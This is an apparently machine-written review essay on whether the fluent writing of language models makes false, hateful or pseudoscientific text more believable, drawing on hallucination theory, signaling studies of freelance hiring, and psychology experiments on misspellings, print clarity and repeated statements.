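# Fluent harmful text from language models and whether readers trust it

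## Fluent harmful text and the claim to be tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting which words are likely to come next. Their output is nearly always grammatical and well organized, but some of it is false, hateful or pseudoscientific. Since 2019 researchers and AI companies have worried that good writing makes such text easier to believe.

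A false claim about health shows what is at issue. Here it is in clumsy form:

> antibiotic they are cure the flu, you take 5 day and it clear out virus from airway, so ill is shorter and family dont catch

And in polished prose:

> Antibiotics cure influenza. A five-day course clears the virus from the airways, which shortens the illness and keeps the family from catching it.

Both versions make the same assertions and offer no evidence. Both are wrong because antibiotics act on bacteria and influenza is a virus. They differ in grammar, spelling, punctuation and sentence division, so a reader who trusts the polished version more is responding to the writing, or to a guess about who wrote it. Real comparisons rarely separate the writing from the claims this well. If the polished version began with "Clinical trials show that", it would make an extra claim, and researchers could no longer tell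 whether the wording or the supposed trials had persuaded people.

### How a model writes well without checking facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that no statement in that text is labelled true or false, so the model learns only what fluent language looks like. Spelling mistakes disappear with enough training because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern the model could learn. Even a model trained on error-free text can still produce false statements. Weidinger and colleagues' *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a model that has read "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" and then assigns a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", whether or not Leila has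 one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They turn the model into a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. They then prove that a pretrained model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice this classifier's misclassification rate. Spelling errors can be rare because valid and invalid spellings are easy to tell apart, but errors about birthdays the model has never seen must be common because it has no way to tell the right dates from the wrong ones. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least about the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. For example, if 20% of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

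That result applies only to pretraining. Later training, web search and consistency checks all reduce false answers but don't eliminate them, and some of the later training rewards answers that people like, which causes other problems. A model can also decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, while the older o4-mini declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. Both models write clean English, so readers can't detect this difference from the quality of the prose.

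### Terms

A polished text has correct grammar, smooth sentences and orderly structure, whether or not its content is true. Processing fluency is a reader's sense of how easy a statement is to take in. The two often go together, but a well-edited paper on enzyme kinetics is hard for most people to read, while a misspelled slogan is easy to understand. Psychologists have mostly studied processing fluency, for instance by changing the typeface or repeating a statement. Their results apply to polish only to the extent that polish makes reading easier.

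A text is coherent when it stays on its subject and its parts fit together. Authoritative style is wording that signals expertise, such as a confident tone, technical terms, citations or the form of a journal article. Weidinger and colleagues invented an example in which a model answers a question about constant marital fights by citing a nonexistent study, with a year and a figure of 65%, in favor of "physical escalation". The answer is also polished, but the citation adds a claim that evidence exists, which good grammar alone does not.

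Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact when nobody asked for a falsehood. The antibiotics sentence could be any of these. It is a hallucination if a chatbot gives it to a patient who asked an honest question, and disinformation if a pill seller has the same chatbot write it and posts it as an advertisement. A customer who believes the advertisement and passes it on is spreading misinformation in good faith. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues for treating hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation, because a model has no motives or beliefs and many existing remedies assume a communicator who does. The distinction matters a good deal for remedies and blame, but less for a reader's first response, because the words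 on the screen are the same.

Pseudoscience is harder to define. Hansson (1996) set two criteria: the activity or teaching is not scientific, and its major proponents try to create the impression that it is. The second criterion is hard to apply to machine-written text, since a bogus cure recommended by a chatbot may have no proponent. The US National Science Foundation adopted a definition that suits generated text better because it is based on the claims themselves. Claims are pseudoscience if their presentation makes them appear scientific although they lack supporting evidence and plausibility. Authoritative style is therefore part of the definition, and a false claim made without technical terms or citations would not count as pseudoscience.

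Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sex. It need not contain a factual claim, and it can do harm even if readers don't believe it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, distinguish the psychological harm to members of the group who come across such text from the harm done when it reinforces other readers' prejudices or helps extremists recruit. Whether readers find the text credible matters mainly for the second kind of harm.

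### What the studies measure

Experiments on whether readers "believe" a text measure different things. Perceived accuracy is a judgment about a claim. Credibility is a rating of how believable or trustworthy a text or its source is, and a reader may find an article professional but still think its main claim is wrong. Belief change, or persuasion, is a measured shift in what people believe or intend after reading, so researchers must also measure readers' beliefs or intentions beforehand or compare them with people who did not read the text. A high accuracy rating alone does not show persuasion, because a reader who rates "antibiotics cure flu" as accurate may have already believed it.

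Sharing a claim is also separate from judging it accurate, since a person can do either without the other. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, showed people 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. They asked one randomly chosen group whether each claim was accurate, and the other whether they would consider sharing the story online. Most of the public concern is about behavior, such as taking the pills or refusing a vaccine.

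Researchers seldom measure how misinformation affects behavior. Murphy and colleagues' *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (2023) reviewed 759 studies that showed participants misinformation. Belief in the misinformation was an outcome in 78% of them, and intention to share it in 18%. About 11% asked about plans for offline behavior, such as getting vaccinated. Under 2% recorded any actual behavior, and the only offline behavior among these was how fast people tapped keys in a laboratory. Fewer than 7% left any delay between showing the misinformation and measuring its effect. Of the studies that used text, 63% showed one or two sentences. Texts that short leave little room for structure or coherence to have an effect, and these are among the qualities that most distinguish a language model's output from a clumsy post.

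A rating of false items alone can mislead, because some people and some conditions produce higher ratings for everything. The usual correction is discernment, the average rating given to true items minus the average rating given to false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate accuracy from 1 to 7:

| Version | True items | False items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
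| Polished | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Polish has raised belief in both the false and the true items by a full point, and people separate true from false exactly as well as before. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend using this ability to separate true from false, called discernment, as the main outcome, and then checking whether belief in true items, false items or both changed. They were concerned with remedies for misinformation. A warning that makes people doubt everything will look like a success if researchers show only false headlines, but it may do more harm than good because true news is far more common than false news. The same reasoning applies to polish, yet fewer than 7% of the studies in the review by Murphy and colleagues reported discernment.

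### Where the worry came from

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a small version at once and larger ones in May, August and November. This "staged release" was meant to give people time to assess each model before the next. GPT-2 was weak by present standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half of its samples were reasonable.

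In August 2019, OpenAI reported that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples, as a disinformation team might, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In November, OpenAI published credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes of the model: 6.07 for the medium version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The company cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest model, and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of fluency alone, because a larger model writes smoother sentences but also keeps to the subject better and invents more plausible details.

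Bender and colleagues argued that readers supply part of the coherence they find in machine-written text. People understand each other by working out what a speaker believes and intends, and they read machine-written text the same way, although on this account nothing in the machine corresponds to an intention. Whether language models have any grasp of meaning is disputed, but in either case, someone who assumes an accountable author behind a text may place unearned trust in it. In the paper's most concrete example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues feared that fluent output over longer passages would remove the cues that might otherwise alert people to such errors.

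Weidinger and colleagues listed misinformation as one of several classes of harm from language models and thought false answers could do the most damage in medicine and law. In one of their examples, a person reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, which are symptoms of an aneurysm, and the model replies that it is probably a hangover. They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it. This argument is plausible, but it concerns a model's track record and would apply equally to an accurate model that wrote badly.

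Neither paper tested how wording affects readers. In 2025 Shao still described the persuasiveness of fluent, coherent and authoritative hallucinations as speculative and said it needed empirical validation.

### The claim in four parts

The worry contains several claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others:

1. Readers believe a polished falsehood more than a clumsy one.
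2. Readers believe a falsehood written by a model at least as much as one written by a person.
3. Readers cannot tell polished true text from polished false text.
4. This makes generated hate and pseudoscience more harmful.

To isolate the effect of polish, an experiment has to hold the claim fixed and change only the writing, as in the antibiotics example. Comparisons between models and human writers address a more practical question: whether a propagandist loses anything by using a model instead of a person. The answer depends on how skilled and motivated the person is. A model's article will usually also differ from a person's in argument, length and detail, so a better result for the model's article does not show that its prose was the reason.

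The claim that readers cannot tell true from false is stronger than it sounds, because discernment would have to fall to about zero, and for ordinary news it starts high. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. People were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so they erred towards skepticism. However, most of the items were headlines, and false headlines are often easy to recognize because they are sensational or politically slanted. A model can write a false paragraph that is no more sensational or slanted than a true one. Whether readers still do well with such text is an open question that headline studies cannot settle. A modest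 loss of discernment would be harmful even if discernment stayed well above zero.

Harm is the hardest part to establish. Pseudoscience does harm only if people come across the text, believe it and act on it, and almost no experiment follows people through to that last step. Hate speech can hurt the people it targets without convincing anyone, so credibility ratings don't capture all of the harm. Models could also increase harm by making such text easy to produce in bulk, even if each piece were no more believable than what people wrote before.

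## Why readers take good writing as a sign of truth

Readers might believe the polished antibiotics sentence more than the clumsy one for at least three reasons. The polished sentence is easier to read, and they may mistake that ease for truth. Years of reading may have taught them that statements that are easy to read are usually true. They may also guess from the prose that an educated and careful person wrote it. All three could hold at once, but they lead to different expectations about who will be misled and what would help.

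### Ease mistaken for truth

In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) argues that people notice how easy or hard their thinking feels but seldom notice why. A page may be hard to read because the reader is tired, the light is poor or the argument is muddled, and the difficulty feels much the same in each case. In one of his examples, people who read exercise instructions in an awkward typeface expected the exercise to be difficult.

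According to Schwarz, people judge a claim by asking some of five questions: whether others believe it, whether it fits what they already know, whether it is consistent, whether there is evidence for it, and whether the source is credible. Answering any of these properly takes effort, so people can instead go by how easy the claim is to take in. Widely shared claims feel familiar, for instance, and consistent stories are easier to follow than contradictory ones. Ease can therefore make a claim seem more likely to be true on all five questions.

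If this is right, the effect should disappear when readers attribute the feeling of ease to something unrelated to truth. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, found partial support for this. Repetition did less to make statements seem true when people believed that hidden images were influencing their feelings. By analogy, readers who think a text reads well because a chatbot wrote it should discount the ease. Schwarz also notes that ease has more influence when it changes from one item to the next. A polished falsehood should therefore gain more credibility among clumsy posts than in a feed where everything reads smoothly.

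### Ease as a learned cue

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that it is reasonable to judge truth by how easy a statement is to process, as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. They analyze repetition, which makes statements easier to process, and assume at first that it does so equally for true and false ones. The chance that an easy statement is true then equals the share of true statements among those the person has met. If that share is 90%, and people accept 60% of easy statements whether or not they are true, they judge correctly 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected from a coin toss, but accepting every easy statement would be correct 90% of the time.

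Under that assumption, how easy a statement is to process doesn't help people tell whether it is true. The argument therefore needs a further claim, that people repeat true statements more often than false ones. For example, the pyramid of Cheops has only one correct height, so everyone who gets it right repeats the same figure, while those who get it wrong give many different ones. This reasoning works less well for a popular myth, which many people repeat in the same form.

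It is also unclear how far the argument extends from repetition to wording. *Truth feels easy*, a set of five experiments with 712 participants, tested whether true statements feel easier than false ones. People rated true statements as easier to read when they knew which were true, but one experiment found no such difference for statements whose truth they didn't know. Ease seems to have depended on what people already believed. If so, it can't help someone judge an unfamiliar claim about influenza.

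People can unlearn the habit of treating easy reading as a sign of truth. In Unkelbach (2007), *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants trained to associate easy reading with falsehood later judged harder-to-read statements as more likely to be true. If readers are misattributing a feeling, as in Schwarz's account, telling them where the feeling comes from may be enough. But if they have learned a rule, as this study suggests, they may need to find repeatedly that fluent statements are false, and people reading health advice online rarely get such feedback.

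### Good prose as a costly signal

Readers can also infer something about a writer from polished prose. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that a difficult action can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have the quality than for those who lack it. Writing a clear article about influenza used to require education, time and perhaps an editor, and a writer with those advantages was more likely to know that antibiotics don't treat influenza. Now anyone can get clear prose from a language model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, use the term "Fluency Trap" for what happens if readers keep trusting polished prose as though it were still hard to produce.

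Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis once new evidence is in, shows how much a reader could lose. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that half of all texts are true, and that 80% of true texts and 20% of false ones are polished. Then

P(true given polished) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

Now suppose that models raise the share of polished falsehoods to 80% and change nothing else. Out of 100 texts:

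| | Polished and true | Polished and false | Chance that a polished text is true | Chance that a clumsy text is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After | 40 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Polish no longer helps predict whether a text is true, so it has no cue validity. A reader with the old habit still assumes that a polished text has a 0.8 probability of being true, and so trusts it too much. The same reader assumes a probability of 0.2 for a clumsy text, and so wrongly dismisses accurate posts by people who write badly. The rule "believe polished texts and reject clumsy ones" used to give the right answer for 80 texts in 100 and now gives it for 50.

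In this example, polished falsehoods have become more common, but each is no more persuasive than before. If models also tripled the number of false texts, there would be 120 polished falsehoods and 40 polished truths, and the chance that a polished text is true would fall further, to 0.25. This second drop would come from the greater number of falsehoods, since polish is already useless as a cue.

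The example also assumes that readers don't adapt. People who learn that good prose has become easy to produce should stop relying on it, and researchers have observed this in hiring.

### What happened when good writing became cheap

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers send short written proposals and price bids for one-off jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score each proposal, mainly on how closely it was tailored to the job post, and used click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on it.

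Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on how well a proposal was tailored to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. The score was useful to employers because workers who spent more time on proposals tailored them better and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring of 2024, the same increase in score helped only as much as cutting the bid by about $15. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, higher scores were now associated with less time spent writing, and among roughly 1,700 hires the score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Employers had therefore adjusted only in part, since they still favored higher-scoring proposals even though the score seemed to have stopped predicting good work.

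Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of the market before ChatGPT, and nobody observed them in actual hiring.

The study is good evidence that a signal can be destroyed when writing takes little effort, but that signal was how well a proposal was tailored to the job. Galdin and Silbert scored four general qualities separately from tailoring: clear and mostly grammatical English, a professional tone, mention of relevant skills, and mention of relevant experience. Even before ChatGPT, the combined score for these had no statistically significant value to employers. A worker could write one excellent proposal and paste it into a hundred applications, so good English showed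 little about interest in a particular job. These employers apparently did not take good English as a sign of competence, though readers of a news article or a health page may still do so.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a second study of the same site, examined more than five million cover letters from 2023, around the launch of the AI tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it fell more among employers who had recently hired for similar work. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who had tailored their own letters lost some of the benefit. Employers instead gave more weight to workers' past records, which may make it harder for newcomers to find work.

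The results from Freelancer.com probably show adaptation under favorable conditions, because employers who make repeated hires find out whether they chose well and lose money if they didn't. Someone who reads a false claim about a vaccine, by contrast, may never learn that it was false.

Research on scientific papers comes closer to testing whether good writing is a sign of truth. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They identified probable help from a language model by word patterns in the abstracts, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of such help, but a lower chance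 among papers with them. Expert scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

The result shows that complex writing stopped being a good sign of quality in these papers. It does not show that using a model makes a paper worse, because weaker researchers may rely more on models and reviewers may mark down prose that sounds like a machine. Publication is also a rough measure of quality, and the detector can make mistakes. The reviewers were apparently not misled by elaborate prose, since they gave lower scores to the model-assisted papers that had the most of it. A hurried reader outside the field might be misled more easily.

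### When hard words sound expert

The complex writing in that study was by definition harder to read. If people mistake ease for truth, difficult prose should hurt a paper, yet among the papers without signs of AI help it went with success. Consider a third version of the antibiotics claim:

> A five-day antimicrobial regimen eradicates influenza virus from the respiratory tract.

Most people will find this technical wording harder to understand than "a five-day course clears the virus from the airways", but it may impress them more because it sounds like a doctor wrote it. An experiment that makes text "more polished" could therefore make it either easier to read or more authoritative while making it less of the other.

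Schwarz's account allows for difficult writing to raise belief. He holds that what people conclude from a feeling depends on how they explain it, and someone reading about virology may attribute the difficulty to the depth of the subject. That is plausible, but it weakens the theory's predictions. If both ease and difficulty can raise belief, researchers need to specify in advance when each will do so.

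Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, examined 21.36 million scientific abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found a sharp change in 2024, when the vocabulary became more complex and the sentence structure simpler. Model-assisted prose might therefore sound expert and still read fairly smoothly, but the study did not measure readers' reactions.

Not all of the change in scientific writing is due to AI, either. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the density of technical terms had been rising throughout the decade. The use of 796 common words, out of 14,484 words tested, surged after 2022, but most other trends in the writing continued much as before.

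### Epistemia

Some philosophers and social scientists think the focus on false statements misses a wider problem. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A person feels informed because an answer sounds right, without having weighed any evidence. A search engine leaves the user to compare documents and decide which to trust, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer that may omit any disagreement among the sources.

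Epistemia does not depend on how often the model is wrong. On this view, a person who accepts a correct answer without judging it has also lost something, and better models make the problem worse because they give people less reason to check. Discernment scores would not detect this harm, so a researcher would have to measure whether people still look for evidence, compare sources and change their minds.

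The paper by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is conceptual and contains no experiment on readers. Part of its argument rests on the claim that models must always produce an answer and can't withhold judgment, which is hard to accept as it stands because some models, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini, often decline to answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that a refusal is only more predicted text, but a person who receives one has no answer to adopt. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts their warning because a chatbot's answer can have the technical vocabulary, order and confidence by which people usually recognize knowledge, even if nobody has checked it. It objects to the comparison between human and machine judgment on which they base the warning.

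People also accept answers from doctors and encyclopedias without weighing the evidence themselves, and they are usually right to. The important questions are whether the source deserves that trust and whether someone has checked its work. Epistemia may not require polished writing, because a blunt, badly written answer could end a person's search just as quickly if it came from a system they relied on.

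### Vigilant readers and deliberate clumsiness

Readers may be harder to sway with good prose than this section has so far suggested. Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that if people believed whatever they heard, liars would exploit them until they had no reason to listen, and communication would break down. Since people do still listen to each other, they must have ways of protecting themselves. They consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what they already know. Mercier (2020) makes this case at length in *Not Born Yesterday* and argues that people more often err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. The lean towards skepticism that Pfänder and Altay found in judgments of news is consistent with this.

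If this view is correct, polish should matter little to readers who know the subject, know the source or have a good argument to consider. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants relied on whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Adding a picture, which should have made the statement easier to process, had no effect. The experiment tested pictures rather than polished writing, but the result shows that people can disregard ease of processing when they have a better basis for judgment.

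Good writing can still mislead vigilant readers. A careful reader who knows nothing about an author may look for signs of competence in the writing, but those signs are less reliable when polished prose takes little effort to produce. The costly-signal explanation is therefore compatible with vigilance. Polish probably misleads readers most when a claim is new to them, the source is unknown and checking takes effort, as with much health advice from strangers online.

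Deceivers don't always want to look credible. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why fraudsters send emails telling a story so notorious that most people laugh at it. He argued that sending the email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with each person who replies takes hours. An absurd story puts off the people who would have backed out later and leaves the most credulous. Herley's argument is about the story, but bad grammar could serve the same purpose.

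Suppose each victim pays $2,000, and each exchange with someone who never pays costs the scammer $20 in time. A convincing email draws replies from 10 future victims and 1,990 other people, so the scammer takes in $20,000 but spends $39,800, a loss of $19,800. A ridiculous email draws replies from only 6 future victims and 94 others, and earns $12,000 − $1,880 = $10,120. If a language model handles the correspondence for 10 cents per exchange, the convincing email becomes the more profitable one, earning about $19,800 against $11,990 for the ridiculous one. Language models may therefore remove one reason scammers have for writing badly, in addition to making convincing emails easier to write.

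This reasoning applies only when a deceiver has to spend effort on each person who responds. A propagandist who wants readers to believe an article, or a pill seller who takes payment through a web page, gains nothing by putting people off.

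## Psychology experiments on clear, faulty and learned-sounding text

The closest tests of the two antibiotics sentences come from psychologists who added mistakes to ordinary writing. Their experiments did not involve language models, so the results show how readers respond to good and bad writing in general. Other researchers have varied how easy a statement is to read or how learned it sounds, and their results help explain that response.

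### Misspellings and capital letters

For *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* (2020), Witchel, Thompson and colleagues asked 301 people in Britain to rate the trustworthiness of posts about multiple sclerosis, written in the style of an unmoderated health forum. Each post was 70–100 words long and came in four versions: clean, with five misspellings such as "pisitive" and "theere", with five words or phrases in capitals, or with both misspellings and capitals. Participants saw one version of each of nine posts and rated it on a slider scored from 0 to 100. The instructions defined a trustworthy statement as one they would be prepared to act on, and did not mention spelling. For *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (2022), Witchel, Jones and colleagues ran a similar experiment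 with 100 people, using either two or five misspellings.

| Fault added to a clean post | Participants in the experiment | Points of trust lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Five words or phrases in capitals | 301 | 6.4 |
| Five misspellings | 301 | 8.9 |
| Both of these | 301 | 14.3 |
| Two misspellings | 100 | 5.9 |
| Five misspellings | 100 | 13.6 |

Readers' trust in a post kept falling with each further mistake. There is probably a limit to this, as Witchel and colleagues cite an earlier study of recruiters in which ten spelling errors in a job application did no more damage than five. The two estimates for five misspellings differ, but their margins of error overlap.

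In a pilot test, ratings of a single post had a standard deviation of 19 to 28 points, so the 8.9-point loss is between a third and a half of a standard deviation. Content mattered more, since the least and most trusted posts were about 27 points apart when both were without errors. But errors could reverse the order of two posts with similar ratings. In the larger experiment's estimates, an error-free post about vitamin D scored about 53 and another error-free post about 47. Five misspellings would lower the vitamin D post to about 44, below the other post.

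This is good evidence that clumsy writing makes a text less credible when readers know neither the subject nor the author. Witchel and colleagues chose multiple sclerosis because most healthy people know little about it. Patients might respond differently. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 30 people how they had made their ratings. Nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, and only a fifth mentioned things they already knew.

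The study compared faulty posts with ordinary competent ones, so it is better evidence of what a careless writer loses than of what a competent writer would gain if a model improved the prose. The researchers also chose misspellings that they expected readers to notice, so subtler mistakes might harm a writer less.

### Grammar in the news

Errors have had less consistent effects in news articles. Appelman and Schmierbach (2018) ran four experiments, according to the journalism site NewsLab. In the first two, 106 students and 166 online workers read an article with either zero or ten grammatical errors. The students rated the article with errors lower in quality, but the online workers' ratings did not differ significantly. In the other two, 159 online workers and 164 students read an article with zero, ten or thirty errors, and errors lowered both groups' ratings of quality, credibility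 and informativeness. An article apparently needs many errors before readers consistently rate it lower.

One reason may be that readers miss errors. Appelman, in *Numbers in News Articles*, tested 300 people on articles that contained numbers and mathematical errors. Many had trouble recognizing the errors afterwards, but those who thought they had seen some rated the article and its source lower, whether or not the errors were there. Cause and effect could run either way, since someone who already distrusts an article may be quicker to remember mistakes in it.

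Another reason is that a news article usually comes from a known outlet. Gramacho, in *If You Make a Mistake, Fix It*, gave Brazilian readers one of five versions of a health story and attributed it either to the news site G1 or to a WhatsApp message. Readers found the same text more credible when it was attributed to G1. Grammatical errors generally didn't affect its credibility or readers' intention to get vaccinated, although on G1 a corrected version did better than one with serious errors. Readers seem to have relied more on the outlet than on the prose, which fits the idea that polish matters most when the source is unknown.

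Planted errors are somewhat artificial, so Fred Vultee of Wayne State University used eight real articles that had been published with poor editing. According to the American Press Institute, readers noticed the poor editing, and it affected their view of the news and their willingness to pay for it. But good editing covers more than polish, since an editor may also correct facts and reorganize a story.

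### Ease without any clue about the writer

Misspellings could lower trust in a post by making it harder to read or by suggesting that the writer is careless or poorly educated. Some evidence favors the second explanation. In *Grammatical Versus Pragmatic Error* (2016), 169 businesspeople commented on emails containing mistakes and found errors by non-native English speakers less bothersome than errors by native speakers. If only reading difficulty mattered, the writer's first language should have made no difference. But the study measured annoyance rather than distrust.

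To isolate the effect of reading ease, researchers have to vary something that gives readers no information about the writer, such as the color of the print. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier ones true more often.

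The result supports the theory that people mistake ease for truth, but the effect was very small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) gives it as d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. At that size, a randomly chosen score from the clear-print condition would be higher than one from the other condition only about 54% of the time. Later experiments on print contrast found much larger effects, 0.51 in one case and over 1 in another, so the effect's size depends heavily on the setup.

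Rhyme is closer to polished writing because it changes the wording itself. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people judged rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", to be more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning ("alcohol unmasks"). The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate the poetry from the meaning. There is little evidence of this kind on medical subjects. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 30 experiments on ease of processing, found only five studies related to health care.

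### Repeated statements

Most research on ease and belief has used repetition. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements and later judge the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. An earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), found an effect of 0.53 when comparing repeated statements with new ones, and 0.39 when comparing each statement's first rating with its second.

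Ye and colleagues' figure for news headlines was only 0.17, possibly because the trivia in these experiments is deliberately obscure, whereas headlines often give readers something to judge by. The effect can be strong when people know nothing about the subject. In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026) showed 165 participants statements averaging seven words, such as "Women get hiccups more often than men", in the form of Instagram posts. The odds that someone would judge a statement true were about seven times higher if it was repeated, and showing the number of likes did not weaken the effect. Whether a statement was true made no detectable difference to people's answers.

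Ye and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts. Repetition should therefore leave discernment roughly unchanged, as in the invented example where polish raised every rating by one point.

Repetition is an imperfect stand-in for good prose, however. Ye and colleagues found that the effect was no weaker when experimenters reworded a statement instead of repeating it exactly, although few studies had tested this. People may thus be responding more to a familiar claim than to familiar wording, whereas polishing prose changes only the wording. Silva and colleagues trained students to associate either clear print or repetition with falsehood, and found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse than the link between clear print and truth. In a second experiment, students who had learned to distrust clear print did not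 also distrust repeated statements. These differences suggest that results for print or repetition may not hold for prose.

### Judging accuracy at first reading

The effect of repetition nearly vanishes if people judge whether each statement is true when they first read it. Ye and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.10 in such studies, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 0.47 in studies where people only read or listened to the statements.

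Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested whether repetition makes claims about invented brands seem truer. In the first experiment, 527 people read 60 claims, most of them labelled "Advertising" or "Study", and later rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer, and those labelled "Advertising" did not score significantly lower than the other repeated claims. In the second experiment, participants judged the truth of each claim when they first read it, and later rated new and repeated claims as equally true.

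Asking oneself "is this true?" is appealing in practice because it takes very little effort, but the benefit may be brief. Ye and colleagues report that it seems to wear off after about two days. Stopping to judge a claim may keep people from finding it more credible when they encounter it again, but these experiments do not show that the same question would protect anyone from a well-written falsehood the first time they read it.

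### Brain scans, equations and profound nonsense

In several experiments, irrelevant technical material has made readers think better of a text, even though jargon usually makes text harder to read. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave 81 adults with no neuroscience training descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain circuits, which had no bearing on the reasoning.

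Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3:

| | Good explanation | Bad explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | 0.86 | −0.73 | 1.59 |
| With irrelevant neuroscience | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Adding neuroscience barely raised readers' ratings of the good explanations but greatly raised their ratings of the bad ones, which cut the difference between them by more than half. This is worse for readers than a general rise in belief, because it made them less able to tell good reasoning from bad. The neuroscience also impressed students taking a neuroscience course, but not experts.

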